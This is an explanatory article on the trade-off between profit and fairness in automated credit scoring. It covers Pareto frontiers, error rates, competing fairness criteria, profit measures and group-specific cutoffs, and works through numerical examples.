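# Profit and fairness in automated lending: Pareto frontiers and what reducing discrimination costs a lender

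## Approving loans by score and comparing models on two aims

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. It began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large US stores and finance companies, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers relied on it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Some online lenders now approve and price loans with no human involved.

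A model that predicts repayment well may still approve one group of applicants, say older people, far more often than another. Lenders can usually narrow this gap by changing the model or how they use it, but doing so often reduces profit. To estimate how much, analysts often use a Pareto frontier. They measure many models on both profit and fairness, then discard any model if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. The remaining models form the frontier.

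### From past loans to a decision

Developers build scoring models from a large sample of past loans, using what the lender knew about each borrower at the start and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The industry calls repaid loans "goods" and defaulted loans "bads". Bads are scarce because most borrowers repay, and the Federal Reserve gives a traditional rule of thumb that a sample needs at least 1,500 of them.

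The builder then turns the raw records into a short list of characteristics, typically eight to fifteen. One might be the share of a borrower's credit limit already in use, split into ranges of below 50%, 50% to 90%, and above 90%. Logistic regression, a standard method, gives each range a weight so that the weights together best fit the goods and bads in the sample. For a new applicant, the lender adds up the weights that apply. The sum z is the logarithm of the odds of repayment, so the probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% when z is 0 and about 88% when z is 2. Before relying on the model, the builder checks its predictions against a hold-out sample, a portion of the old loans not used to set the weights.

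Commercial scores convert the result to a scale that is easier to read. The most widely used US score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850. About 40% of new accounts given to people scoring below 520 later went bad, compared with less than 1% for people scoring 760 or above. Research on fair lending mostly uses the probability itself. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) defines the score of an applicant with features X as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), where y = 1 means that the applicant repays. Newer methods, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, replace the simple sum of weights with a far more complicated calculation, but lenders can use the output in the same way.

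To turn scores into decisions, a lender needs a cutoff, the score above which it approves an application. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone whose estimated repayment probability exceeds 80%. Each lender sets its own cutoff, depending on what it earns from a repaid loan, what it loses on a default and how much risk it wants to take.

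### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 80 would repay it and 20 would default. The lender approves the 70 applicants whose scores meet its cutoff.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Refused | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With repayment as the positive outcome, the 64 are true positives and the 14 are true negatives: the lender got them right. The 6 are false positives, people who received a loan and defaulted. The 16 are false negatives, people who would have repaid but got no loan. (Some credit-risk work treats default as the positive outcome, which swaps the names.)

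The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom it refuses, here 16 out of 80, or 20%. The denominators are the column totals, not all 100 applicants.

Moving the cutoff reduces one error and increases the other. If the lender lowers it and approves 12 more people, of whom 8 would repay and 4 would default, the false negative rate falls to 10% and the false positive rate rises to 50%. The two errors also do different harm. With a false negative, the lender loses some interest and the applicant loses an opportunity. With a false positive, the lender loses part of the money it lent, and the borrower is left with a debt and, as Kozodoi and colleagues point out, worse access to credit for years.

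In practice, no lender can fill in the whole table, because it learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. The split of the 30 refused applicants into 16 and 14 is therefore always an estimate. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) discusses this problem, which it calls selective labels.

### Gaps from a model without group data

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate. For US credit, these characteristics are listed in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose* covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, as well as income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.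 Lenders generally have to keep all of these out of their scoring, but under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a statistically sound scoring system may include age if it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

If 60 of the 100 applicants are older and the lender approves 48 of them, their approval rate is 80%. If it approves 22 of the 40 younger applicants, their rate is 55%, which leaves a gap of 25 percentage points. The lender could instead compare the two groups' error rates, and formal fairness criteria differ mainly in which of these rates they compare.

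A model with no information on group membership can still produce such gaps, and the simplest reason is that groups differ in the things that predict repayment. For its 2007 report, the Federal Reserve linked the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic data from the Social Security Administration. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower scores on average than older people, although the scoring models did not include race, ethnicity or age. A single cutoff for scores like these will usually lead to different approval rates across groups, even if each score is accurate.

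A model can also discriminate through proxies, which are features that carry information about a protected characteristic. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis from inside the lending company Upstart, notes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all be proxies. A feature need not track the group closely overall. If one of its values occurs only among members of one group, a flexible model can use that value to treat those members differently. Features can also act as a proxy in combination, as when a person's browsing history reveals their gender. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives this example and therefore calls "fairness through unawareness", or deleting the protected attribute, ineffective.

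Federal Reserve staff tested how much proxies mattered in a scorecard by building a scoring model and then re-estimating it on people of a single race. A characteristic that had served only as a stand-in for race should lose its weight in such a sample. Scores barely moved, so the staff concluded that nothing in the model was a substantial proxy for race or ethnicity. When they re-estimated the model within a single age group, scores did change, and they traced the change to the length of a person's credit history. This characteristic had stood in partly for age, which slightly favored the young. But it also predicted repayment among people of the same age, so deleting it would have made the model less accurate. Keeping it, with the weights from the single-age version, removed the age effect with a smaller loss of accuracy.

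That reassuring result on race concerns a conventional model built only from credit records. More flexible models carry a greater risk of treating groups differently. Hurlin and colleagues tested several scoring models for gender differences on a database of retail borrowers. With gender removed from the inputs, most of the models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give an example of a trained model that applied different cutoffs to different groups without access to the protected attribute, because other features were correlated with group membership.

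A blind model can also misjudge a group's average risk, and the error may not disadvantage the group one would expect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same inputs. They found that blind scoring overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, who therefore got somewhat favorable prices. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors but violate US fair lending law.

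### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

A lender that wants a smaller gap can therefore try changing the features, weights, training method or cutoff. Each attempt yields a model with its own profit and gap. The list below gives six invented scorecards, with the gap measured as the difference in approval rates between two groups. Scorecard A is the unconstrained model, which the lender built for profit with no fairness requirement.

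| Scorecard | Profit per 100 euros lent | Gap in points | Result | Profit given up against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 30 | on the frontier | – |
| B | 4.9 | 20 | on the frontier | 2% |
| C | 4.6 | 22 | dominated by B | 8% |
| D | 4.5 | 10 | on the frontier | 10% |
| E | 3.2 | 0 | on the frontier | 36% |
| F | 3.0 | 8 | dominated by E | 40% |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both profit and fairness and better on at least one. B dominates C because it earns more and has a smaller gap, and E dominates F for the same reason. A lender that cares only about profit and the gap has no reason to pick C or F. Neither B nor D dominates the other, because B earns more but D has a smaller gap.

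The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates, here A, B, D and E. To find it, a lender can go through the list once, from most to least profitable, and keep a model only if its gap is smaller than every gap before it. In that order the gaps are 30, 20, 22, 10, 0 and 8, so the lender drops C because its gap of 22 is larger than B's 20, and F because its gap of 8 is larger than E's 0.

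A fairness method can do worse than an ordinary scorecard on both profit and fairness. Kozodoi and colleagues compared methods on real credit data and found one fairness method that, on average, earned less than the scorecard and had larger gaps between groups.

The cost of fairness is the profit a lender gives up, relative to a stated baseline, to reach a stated gap. For D it is (5.0 − 4.5) / 5.0, or 10%. B and D show partial fairness, where the gap is reduced to a stated level above zero, and E shows near-perfect fairness, where the gap is at or close to zero. The distinction matters because the cost per point can change a great deal as the gap shrinks. Going from A to B removes 10 points of gap for 0.1 euros, going from B to D removes another 10 for 0.4 euros, and going from D to E removes the last 10 for 1.3 euros. These numbers are made up, but Kozodoi and colleagues found a similar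 pattern, with an average cost of about 5% for partly reducing the gap and more than 35% for eliminating it.

The frontier doesn't determine which of its models a lender should use. It includes both A, which has the largest gap of all, and E, which earns barely two thirds of A's profit. Hertweck and colleagues tested about 40,000 pairs of cutoffs for women and men in a simplified bank loan example. They scored fairness by how well the worse-off sex fared among people who would repay. Most of the rules on their frontier could be ruled out because they would have lost the bank money, and a few of the rest looked like sensible compromises. But they say their framework has "no principled solution" for choosing among them. The choice depends on how much the people involved care about fairness and how much profit they are willing to lose, within legal limits.

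A frontier also depends on which models the lender compares. Suppose the lender finds a scorecard G with a profit of 4.9 and a gap of 10. G ties with B on profit and with D on the gap, and it dominates both. The frontier shrinks to A, G and E, and the cost of a 10-point gap drops from 10% to 2%, though the applicants haven't changed. Wilms and Heitz object that most earlier work draws the frontier over a restricted set of rules, which can't show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists because a better rule may lie outside the set. Costs read off such a frontier can also be too low if the search missed the most profitable model. If the lender had never built A, its baseline would be B, and D would appear to cost 8% instead of 10%.

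## Measuring lender profit and gaps between groups

To place a model on a frontier, an analyst needs one number for its profit and one for its fairness. Much research on fair machine learning uses accuracy in place of profit, which can mislead. Fairness has several competing measures, and a model that looks fair on one can look unfair on another.

### Accuracy and profit

Accuracy is the share of applicants a rule gets right, either by approving those who would repay or by refusing those who would default. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, the lender approved 64 of the 80 who would repay and refused 14 of the 20 who would default, so its accuracy was 78%. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, at 80%, because most of the applicants would repay.

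Approving everyone would also have been much less profitable for many lenders. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* assumes that a lender needs four repaid loans to make up for one default. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 4, the lender in the example makes 64 − 24 = 40 units. It would make 80 − 80 = 0 if it approved everyone.

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, found a similar mismatch on real loans. They trained a neural network on small business loans that a government organization had made to first-time borrowers, about 31% of whom defaulted, and compared ways of choosing the approval cutoff. On the test loans, approving everyone was right 69.5% of the time and earned about 672,000 euros. A cutoff that balanced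 the costs of the two errors was right 69.2% of the time but earned about 720,000 euros. A third cutoff, chosen with their own profit measure, was right 70.5% of the time and earned about 765,000 euros.

They also fitted a logistic regression to loans for returning borrowers. The cutoff chosen for accuracy and the cutoff chosen for profit were both 83.2% accurate, but the one chosen for profit earned about 1% more. A lender therefore can't work out from accuracy alone how much money changing its rule would cost.

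Another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), has a different weakness. It is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, so it reflects how well the model ranks people at every cutoff, including cutoffs no lender would use. Verbraken and colleagues compared four hypothetical models with the same AUC of 0.65 and found that the best could add more than twice as much profit as the worst.

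### What a loan earns and what it loses

Kozodoi and colleagues measure profit with Expected Maximum Profit, a cost model that Verbraken and colleagues developed. It calculates profit per euro lent from two inputs, the return on a repaid loan and the loss on a loan that ends in default.

Kozodoi and colleagues set the return at 0.2664, or about 27 cents per euro over the life of the loan. Verbraken and colleagues calculate such a return from the interest rate i per period and the number of payments M:

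return = iM / (1 − (1 + i)^(−M)) − 1

For example, a borrower who takes 1,000 euros at 1.6% a month for 30 months pays back about 42.23 euros a month, or 1,267 euros in total, which is a return of 0.267. The formula counts only interest, so it will overstate the margin unless the rate is net of the lender's funding and running costs. The original figure seems to have been 0.2644, a difference too small to matter here. Verbraken and colleagues use that value in an example, and it is also the default in *empCreditScoring* (2019), a software function adapted from their paper.

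The loss on a default varies far more, because some borrowers who default later pay in full and others never pay anything. The model handles this with three cases:

- With probability 0.55, the lender recovers everything and the loss is 0.
- With probability 0.10, it recovers nothing and the loss is 1.
- With the remaining probability of 0.35, the loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

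The average loss is therefore 0.55 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.275 per euro lent. Write r for the return, L for the average loss, G for the number of approved applicants who repay and B for the number who default. If every loan is the same size, then

profit = r × G − L × B

If each of the 100 applicants in the example asks for one euro, the lender makes 0.2664 × 64 − 0.275 × 6 = 15.40 euros.

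To calculate Expected Maximum Profit, Verbraken and colleagues find the most profitable cutoff for each possible size of loss, then average the resulting profits over the distribution of losses. The best cutoff approves nearly everyone when losses are small and is much stricter when losses are total. A real lender has to choose its cutoff before it knows how much it will recover, so the measure is an upper bound on what the model can earn. With a fixed cutoff, the only feature of the loss distribution that affects expected profit is its average, 0.275.

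Verbraken and colleagues also measure a scorecard's profit relative to approving everyone, as the losses it avoids minus the returns it gives up. In the example, refusing 14 applicants who would have defaulted saves 3.85 euros and refusing 16 who would have repaid gives up 4.26 euros, so the lender does 0.41 euros worse than if it had approved everyone. This lender is too strict, given the high return on repaid loans and the small losses on defaults.

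### The break-even probability

An applicant who will repay with probability p earns the lender p × r − (1 − p) × L on average. The break-even probability is the value of p at which this is zero:

p = L / (L + r) = 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.2664) = 0.51

A lender that cares only about profit and has accurate scores should approve everyone above this probability and refuse everyone below it. In the example, 16 of the 30 refused applicants (53%) would have repaid, so refusing the group lost the lender a little money.

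A break-even of 0.51 is low for a lender. It rises quickly as margins get thinner or losses get heavier:

| Return on a repaid loan | Average loss on a default | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2664 | 0.275 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.85 |
| 0.2664 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Researchers at the Philadelphia Fed assume that it takes four repaid loans to offset one default, so a loan breaks even when its probability of repayment is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. They call the ratio a simplification and report that their results also hold for other ratios.

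The general formula in Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, makes it easier to see how accuracy fits in. They allow for two more amounts, a credit a for refusing someone who would default and a charge m for refusing someone who would repay. The best cutoff is then

(a + L) / (a + L + r + m)

Setting a and m to zero gives the break-even above. Maximizing accuracy amounts to giving every correct decision a value of 1 and every mistake a value of 0, so a and r are 1, L and m are 0, and the cutoff is 0.50. This happens to be close to 0.51, so at these prices a lender that maximized accuracy would choose nearly the right cutoff. But a lender with a return of 0.05 should refuse an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying, whom an accuracy-maximizing rule would approve.

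Verbraken and colleagues built their model around loans made between 1997 and 2007, which averaged a little over 1,100 euros, and they caution that other types of credit, such as mortgages, need their own values for the two inputs. They also tested the effect of errors in the inputs. Small errors in the return made little difference, but a large overestimate led the lender to accept too many bad risks. The shape of the loss distribution mattered most. Replacing it with a standard textbook distribution could cut the profit on returning borrowers by about 10%, which is larger than many of the fairness costs that researchers try to measure.

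### A double charge for refused borrowers

There is a further complication in how Kozodoi and colleagues turn these inputs into a profit figure. They describe profit as a comparison with refusing every applicant, so refusing everyone should score zero. But their formula also subtracts the return r for each refused applicant who would have repaid:

reported profit = r × G − L × B − r × (refused applicants who would repay)

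Under this formula, refusing all 100 applicants in the example scores −21.31 euros. The formula counts the cost of refusing a good borrower twice, because the first term already leaves out the return that borrower would have brought in, and the formula then subtracts it again. In the general formula above, the charge m now equals r, and the break-even falls to 0.275 / (0.275 + 2 × 0.2664) = 0.34.

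The published results suggest that the extra charge was used in the calculations and is not just a slip in the write-up. On a data set from the lender Home Credit, where about 8% of applicants default, Kozodoi and colleagues report a profit of 0.0367 per euro and an approval rate of 55.9%. In the worst possible case, where every defaulter was approved, the 47.9% of applicants who were approved and repaid would still bring in 0.128 and the defaults would cost 0.022, leaving a profit of 0.106. The reported profit is only about a third of that minimum, so it must include the extra charge. With the charge, it is consistent with about 2% of all applicants being approved and then defaulting, which is plausible. In the notes published with their code, Kozodoi and colleagues correct a misprint in a different equation but mention no problem with this one.

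The extra charge changes percentage costs in two ways. It lowers the baseline profit, so the same loss in euros becomes a larger percentage. It also changes which fairer models look expensive, as two alternatives to the example scorecard show:

| Rule | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Profit without the charge | Cost | Profit with the charge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 6 | 15.40 | – | 11.14 | – |
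| Stricter | 60 | 6 | 14.33 | 7% | 9.01 | 19% |
| More lenient | 66 | 10 | 14.83 | 4% | 11.10 | 0.3% |

The charge nearly triples the cost of a fairer rule that refuses more good borrowers, and it almost eliminates the cost of one that approves more risky ones. The average costs of about 5% and more than 35% that Kozodoi and colleagues report could therefore overstate lost earnings if the fairer models mostly refused more good borrowers, or understate them if the models mostly approved more bad ones.

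The Home Credit figures also call for caution because the reported profit, 0.0367, is so small that a change of a cent or two per euro can look like a large percentage. The same formula gives a profit of 0.223 for approving everyone, about six times as much. The rule behind the reported figure refuses 44% of applicants when only 8% would default, and it is far from the most profitable one under these prices.

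### Four fairness criteria on the same decisions

Profit depends only on how many repayers and defaulters a lender approves. To measure fairness, the analyst has to split those numbers by group. The 60 older and 40 younger applicants from the earlier example might divide like this:

| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| of whom approved | 44 | 20 |
| Would default | 10 | 10 |
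| of whom approved | 4 | 2 |

Independence, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates across groups. Here the two groups' rates are 80% and 55%, the same 25-point gap as before. This criterion does not depend on who would repay.

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay. Here the lender approves 44 of the 50 older applicants who would repay (88%), but only 20 of the 30 younger ones (67%).

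Separation, also called equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates as well as the equal false negative rates that equal opportunity requires. The false negative rates are 12% for older applicants and 33% for younger ones. The false positive rates are 40% for older applicants and 20% for younger ones, so the lender is also twice as likely to approve an older applicant who would default as a younger one who would.

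Sufficiency requires equal repayment rates among approved applicants. Of the 48 older people the lender approved, 44 repay, or 92%. Of the 22 younger people, 20 repay, or 91%. By this criterion the lender is almost perfectly fair. It could accurately report that its older and younger borrowers repay equally well, even though it turns away a third of the younger applicants who would repay and only an eighth of the older ones. (US fair lending law has its own tests, which match none of these criteria exactly.)

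### Why the criteria conflict

In the example, 83% of older applicants and 75% of younger ones would repay. When repayment rates differ like this, a rule that satisfies one criterion will usually violate another.

Suppose the lender achieves perfect separation, approving 80% of would-be repayers and 30% of would-be defaulters in both groups. Older applicants include more repayers, so more of them get loans. Their approval rate is 0.833 × 80% + 0.167 × 30% = 71.7%, compared with 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 30% = 67.5% for younger applicants. In general, the gap in approval rates under separation is

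(difference in repayment rates) × (approval rate of repayers − approval rate of defaulters)

This is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, in which case its score is useless.

Separation also conflicts with sufficiency. In each group, the odds that an approved applicant repays equal the odds for all applicants times the ratio of the repayers' approval rate to the defaulters'. Separation makes this ratio the same for both groups, here 80 / 30 = 2.67. The odds for older applicants are 5 to 1 overall and 13.3 to 1 among those approved, so 93% of those approved repay. For younger applicants, the odds are 3 to 1 overall and 8 to 1 among those approved, so 89% of those approved repay. The only useful exception is a lender that never approves a defaulter, since everyone it approves repays.

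Independence and sufficiency are easier to combine, because a lender could in principle approve 60% of each group and have 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay. But a stricter version of sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among refused applicants. If two groups have the same approval rate, and the same repayment rates among approved and among refused applicants, their overall repayment rates must also be the same.

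These results rule out only exact equality. In the example, perfect separation leaves gaps of about 4 points in both approval and repayment rates, which many people would consider small. Kozodoi and colleagues found on real credit data that lenders can approximately satisfy several criteria at once, as one would expect when the groups' repayment rates are not far apart.

### Reducing separation to a single number

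A frontier needs one fairness score per model, but separation involves two gaps. Kozodoi and colleagues combine them into a measure they call SP:

SP = ½ × |(FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (FNR₀ − FNR₁)|

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and the subscripts mark the two groups. With older applicants as group 1, the example gives ½ × |(0.40 − 0.20) + (0.33 − 0.12)| = 0.21.

According to the notes accompanying Kozodoi and colleagues' code, the journal's PDF has the group subscripts reversed in the last term. Using that version here would give a value below 0.01, which would wrongly suggest that the lender was nearly fair.

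Even the correct version has a problem, because the two differences can cancel out. Suppose the false positive rates are 0.30 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0, and the false negative rates are 0.25 and 0.15. Then

SP = ½ × |(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.15 − 0.25)| = ½ × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0

The score is perfect although both error rates differ by 10 points. The model is worse at judging group 1. It approves a larger share of that group's defaulters and refuses a larger share of its repayers, as might happen if the lender has less information about them. It refuses 25% of repayers in group 1 and 15% in group 0. Averaging the absolute gaps instead, as ½ × (|FPR₁ − FPR₀| + |FNR₀ − FNR₁|), would give 0.10 and avoid the problem.

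SP behaves this way because it is a kind of approval gap. The false negative rate is 1 minus the approval rate among repayers, so FNR₀ − FNR₁ is how much more often the lender approves repayers in group 1 than in group 0. FPR₁ − FPR₀ is the same gap for defaulters. SP averages the two, which gives the gap in approval rates that would exist if each group were half repayers and half defaulters. In the older and younger example, those approval rates would be 64% and 43%, a gap of 21 points. The actual gap is 25 points.

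The actual approval gap weights repayers and defaulters by their real shares, so it will usually differ from SP, but both are calculated from each group's approval rates among repayers and defaulters. The correlation of 0.95 that Kozodoi and colleagues found between independence and separation is therefore partly a result of how they measured separation. Because of this measure, a model at the "perfectly fair" end of a frontier drawn with SP may still have unequal error rates.

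### Is separation the right goal for lending?

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation as the criterion for judging a scorecard. Its main advantage over independence is allowing approval rates to differ when repayment rates do, so a lender doesn't have to approve people who are likely to default just to match another group's approval rate, which would hurt both the lender and the borrowers. It also protects creditworthy applicants better than sufficiency does, since the example lender passes sufficiency while refusing a third of creditworthy young applicants. Unlike equal opportunity, separation considers wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, which matters because a bad loan can do a borrower lasting harm.

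The main objection is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the lender treats people. Imagine a lender whose scores are exactly right and who approves everyone with at least a 51% chance of repaying, whatever their group. Each applicant has a 90%, 60% or 30% chance:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance | 70 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance | 20 | 30 |
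| Applicants with a 30% chance | 10 | 30 |
| False negative rate | 4% | 14% |
| False positive rate | 68% | 43% |

The lender treats any two people identically if they have the same chance of repaying, but it badly violates separation. To satisfy separation, it would have to treat some equally risky people differently or use less accurate scores. Whether that change would be fair depends largely on why group B has more high-risk applicants. If the cause is past discrimination, one might want the lender to compensate for it. If the groups differ for another reason, such as one having more recent graduates, the case for compensating is weaker.

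Philosophers have made a similar argument. Hertweck and colleagues discuss examples by Brian Hedden and Robert Long in which groups have unequal error rates but nobody seems wronged. They reply that group membership has no causal effect on anything in those examples. In their view, fairness measures should only compare groups whose membership plausibly influences outcomes or predictions, as race does in a racist society. This answers the examples, but the lender still has to decide which groups qualify.

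Equal false positive rates are also an odd goal in themselves. In the example of older and younger applicants, the lender approves 40% of older would-be defaulters and 20% of younger ones. It could close that gap by lending to two more young people who will default, which probably wouldn't help them. The Philadelphia Fed found a related problem with equal opportunity. Applicants from low- and moderate-income neighborhoods who would repay were less likely to get loans than similar applicants elsewhere. Lowering the cutoff for those neighborhoods could close the gap, but more borrowers there would default and face debt collectors and damaged credit scores.

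A lender can measure independence using only its decisions, and sufficiency using only the repayment records of people who got loans. Separation and equal opportunity are harder to measure because they also depend on which refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can only estimate.

### Measuring fairness by borrowers' welfare

All four criteria can also be satisfied in ways that help nobody. The example lender could achieve independence by refusing 15 more older applicants, which would make both approval rates 55% without approving any more younger applicants. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how much the decisions help or harm applicants.

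Gupta and colleagues assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, and define a group's welfare as the average value across its members. Suppose a loan that the borrower repays is worth 1 to them, a loan that ends in default is worth −2, and a refusal is worth 0. These values are invented, but they give:

- Older applicants: (44 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 60 = 0.60
- Younger applicants: (20 × 1 − 2 × 2) / 40 = 0.40

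An egalitarian measure uses the difference between groups, which is 0.20 here and ideally zero. A Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the welfare of the worst-off group, which is 0.40 here and ideally as high as possible.

The egalitarian and Rawlsian measures can disagree sharply. If the lender refuses 12 more older applicants who would have repaid, older applicants' welfare falls to (32 − 8) / 60 = 0.40. The egalitarian gap disappears, but the Rawlsian score doesn't change because younger applicants are no better off. The lender also loses about 3.20 euros, or 21% of its profit. On a Rawlsian frontier, the original rule therefore dominates this one.

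Welfare measures can also show when more lending is harmful. Suppose the lender approves five more younger applicants, of whom two repay and three default. Their group's approval rate rises from 55% to 67.5%, which halves the gap in approval rates, but its welfare falls from 0.40 to (22 × 1 − 5 × 2) / 40 = 0.30. With these values, a loan helps a borrower on average only if their chance of repaying is above 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. A lender with a break-even of 51% would profit from lending to people whose chance of repaying is between 51% and 67%, but the loans would leave those borrowers worse off on average.

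The standard criteria are special cases of this approach. If any loan is worth 1 and any refusal 0, a group's welfare is its approval rate, and the egalitarian measure is the independence gap. These values make a loan that ends in default just as good for the borrower as one they repay, which few people would accept if asked directly. If the analyst keeps the same values but counts only people who would repay, the measure becomes the equal opportunity gap. Hertweck and colleagues describe this restriction as a decision about who has a claim to equal treatment.

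The apparent cost of fairness can depend heavily on how a lender measures it. Gupta and colleagues tested this on a public data set of German loan applicants, defining profit as interest minus losses on defaults. With the Rawlsian measure, rules with group-specific cutoffs could keep about 98% of the lender's maximum profit. With the egalitarian measure, removing the gap completely left less than 75%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a Rawlsian score has no natural point at which fairness is complete.

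Gupta and colleagues also measured the profit and welfare of the rules on the frontier between accuracy and equal opportunity. Many were not good compromises between profit and welfare, and the rules as a whole covered only a small part of the range that the lender could reach by optimizing profit and welfare directly.

The drawback of welfare measures is that someone has to choose the values. Hertweck and colleagues suggest working them out with experts and the people affected, and counting only the benefit or harm that comes from the decision itself. The values may differ between groups, since a refusal does more harm to people with few other ways to borrow. If refusing someone who could repay is valued at −0.5 for younger applicants and 0 for older ones, younger applicants' average welfare drops from 0.40 to 0.275 and the egalitarian gap grows from 0.20 to 0.325, although the lender has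 made the same decisions.

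## The best attainable trade-off and the role of separate cutoffs

A frontier drawn from a few scorecards includes some costs that no lender could avoid and others that a better model would remove. To isolate the unavoidable costs, suppose a lender knows every applicant's probability of repaying and only has to decide whom to approve. Simple algebra then gives the best combinations of profit and fairness. The lender usually reaches them by using a different cutoff for each group, which US law generally forbids for characteristics such as race and sex.

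### An example with two groups

In a simple example, two groups are the same size, and repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B. A repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default loses 1, so a loan to an applicant with repayment probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and the lender breaks even at p = 0.5.

With no fairness requirement, the lender approves everyone above 0.5, which is 50% of group A and 16.7% of group B, a gap of 33.3 percentage points. Approved applicants repay 75% of the time in A and 55% of the time in B, so profit per applicant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in A and 0.167 × 0.1 = 0.0167 in B. The average of the two is 0.1333.

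Now suppose the lender wants to narrow the gap in approval rates and may choose a separate cutoff for each group. These are its best options:

| Share of gap closed | Gap in points | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A approved | B approved | Profit per applicant | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0.1333 | – |
| 25% | 25.0 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 46.9% | 21.9% | 0.1320 | 1.0% |
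| 50% | 16.7 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 43.8% | 27.1% | 0.1281 | 3.9% |
| 75% | 8.3 | 0.594 | 0.406 | 40.6% | 32.3% | 0.1216 | 8.8% |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.1125 | 15.6% |

Halving the gap costs 3.9% of profit, and closing it entirely costs 15.6%. Closing the last quarter of the gap costs about seven times as much as closing the first.

At full parity, approved applicants in group B repay only 48.75% of the time, so the lender loses 2.5 cents on each euro it lends them and covers the loss with its profits from group A. Lending to B stops being profitable once the lender has closed 80% of the gap.

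The change affects only people near the old cutoff. Applicants in A with repayment probabilities between 0.5 and 0.625 no longer get loans, and applicants in B with probabilities between 0.375 and 0.5 now do. More than half of these new borrowers in B will default, so whether the change helps them depends on how much a default hurts them.

### Why the first reductions are cheap

At the break-even cutoff, the lender earns nothing on the marginal applicant. It can refuse someone in A with a 0.51 probability of repaying, or approve someone in B with a 0.49 probability, and lose only 0.02 in expected profit on each decision. To close more of the gap, it has to refuse better applicants in A and approve worse ones in B. Closing twice as much of the gap means changing twice as many decisions at twice the average loss, so it costs four times as much.

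The algebra is short. If the lender approves a share a of group A, starting with the safest applicants, its profit per applicant in A is a − a². If it approves a share b of group B, its profit per applicant in B is 0.2b − 0.6b². These peak at approval rates of 1/2 and 1/6, and moving away from the peaks loses (a − 1/2)² in A and 0.6(b − 1/6)² in B. The cheapest way to close the gap by an amount c is to lower A's approval rate by 0.375c and raise B's by 0.625c. Averaged over both groups, this costs

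cost = ½ × [(0.375c)² + 0.6 × (0.625c)²] = 0.1875c²

Closing the whole gap means c = 1/3, which costs 0.0208 per applicant, or 15.6% of 0.1333.

The exact square comes from the even spread of probabilities in the example, but rising costs are a general result. A proof in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) shows that the best attainable trade-off between accuracy and several common gaps is convex, which means that each further reduction costs at least as much as the one before. (When a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, as here, a rule that gives up accuracy gives up profit in proportion.)

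The same pattern appears outside lending. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) estimated the trade-off between user engagement and quality for about 40,000 YouTube videos. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the curve, giving up 5.2% of engagement raised average quality by only 0.3%.

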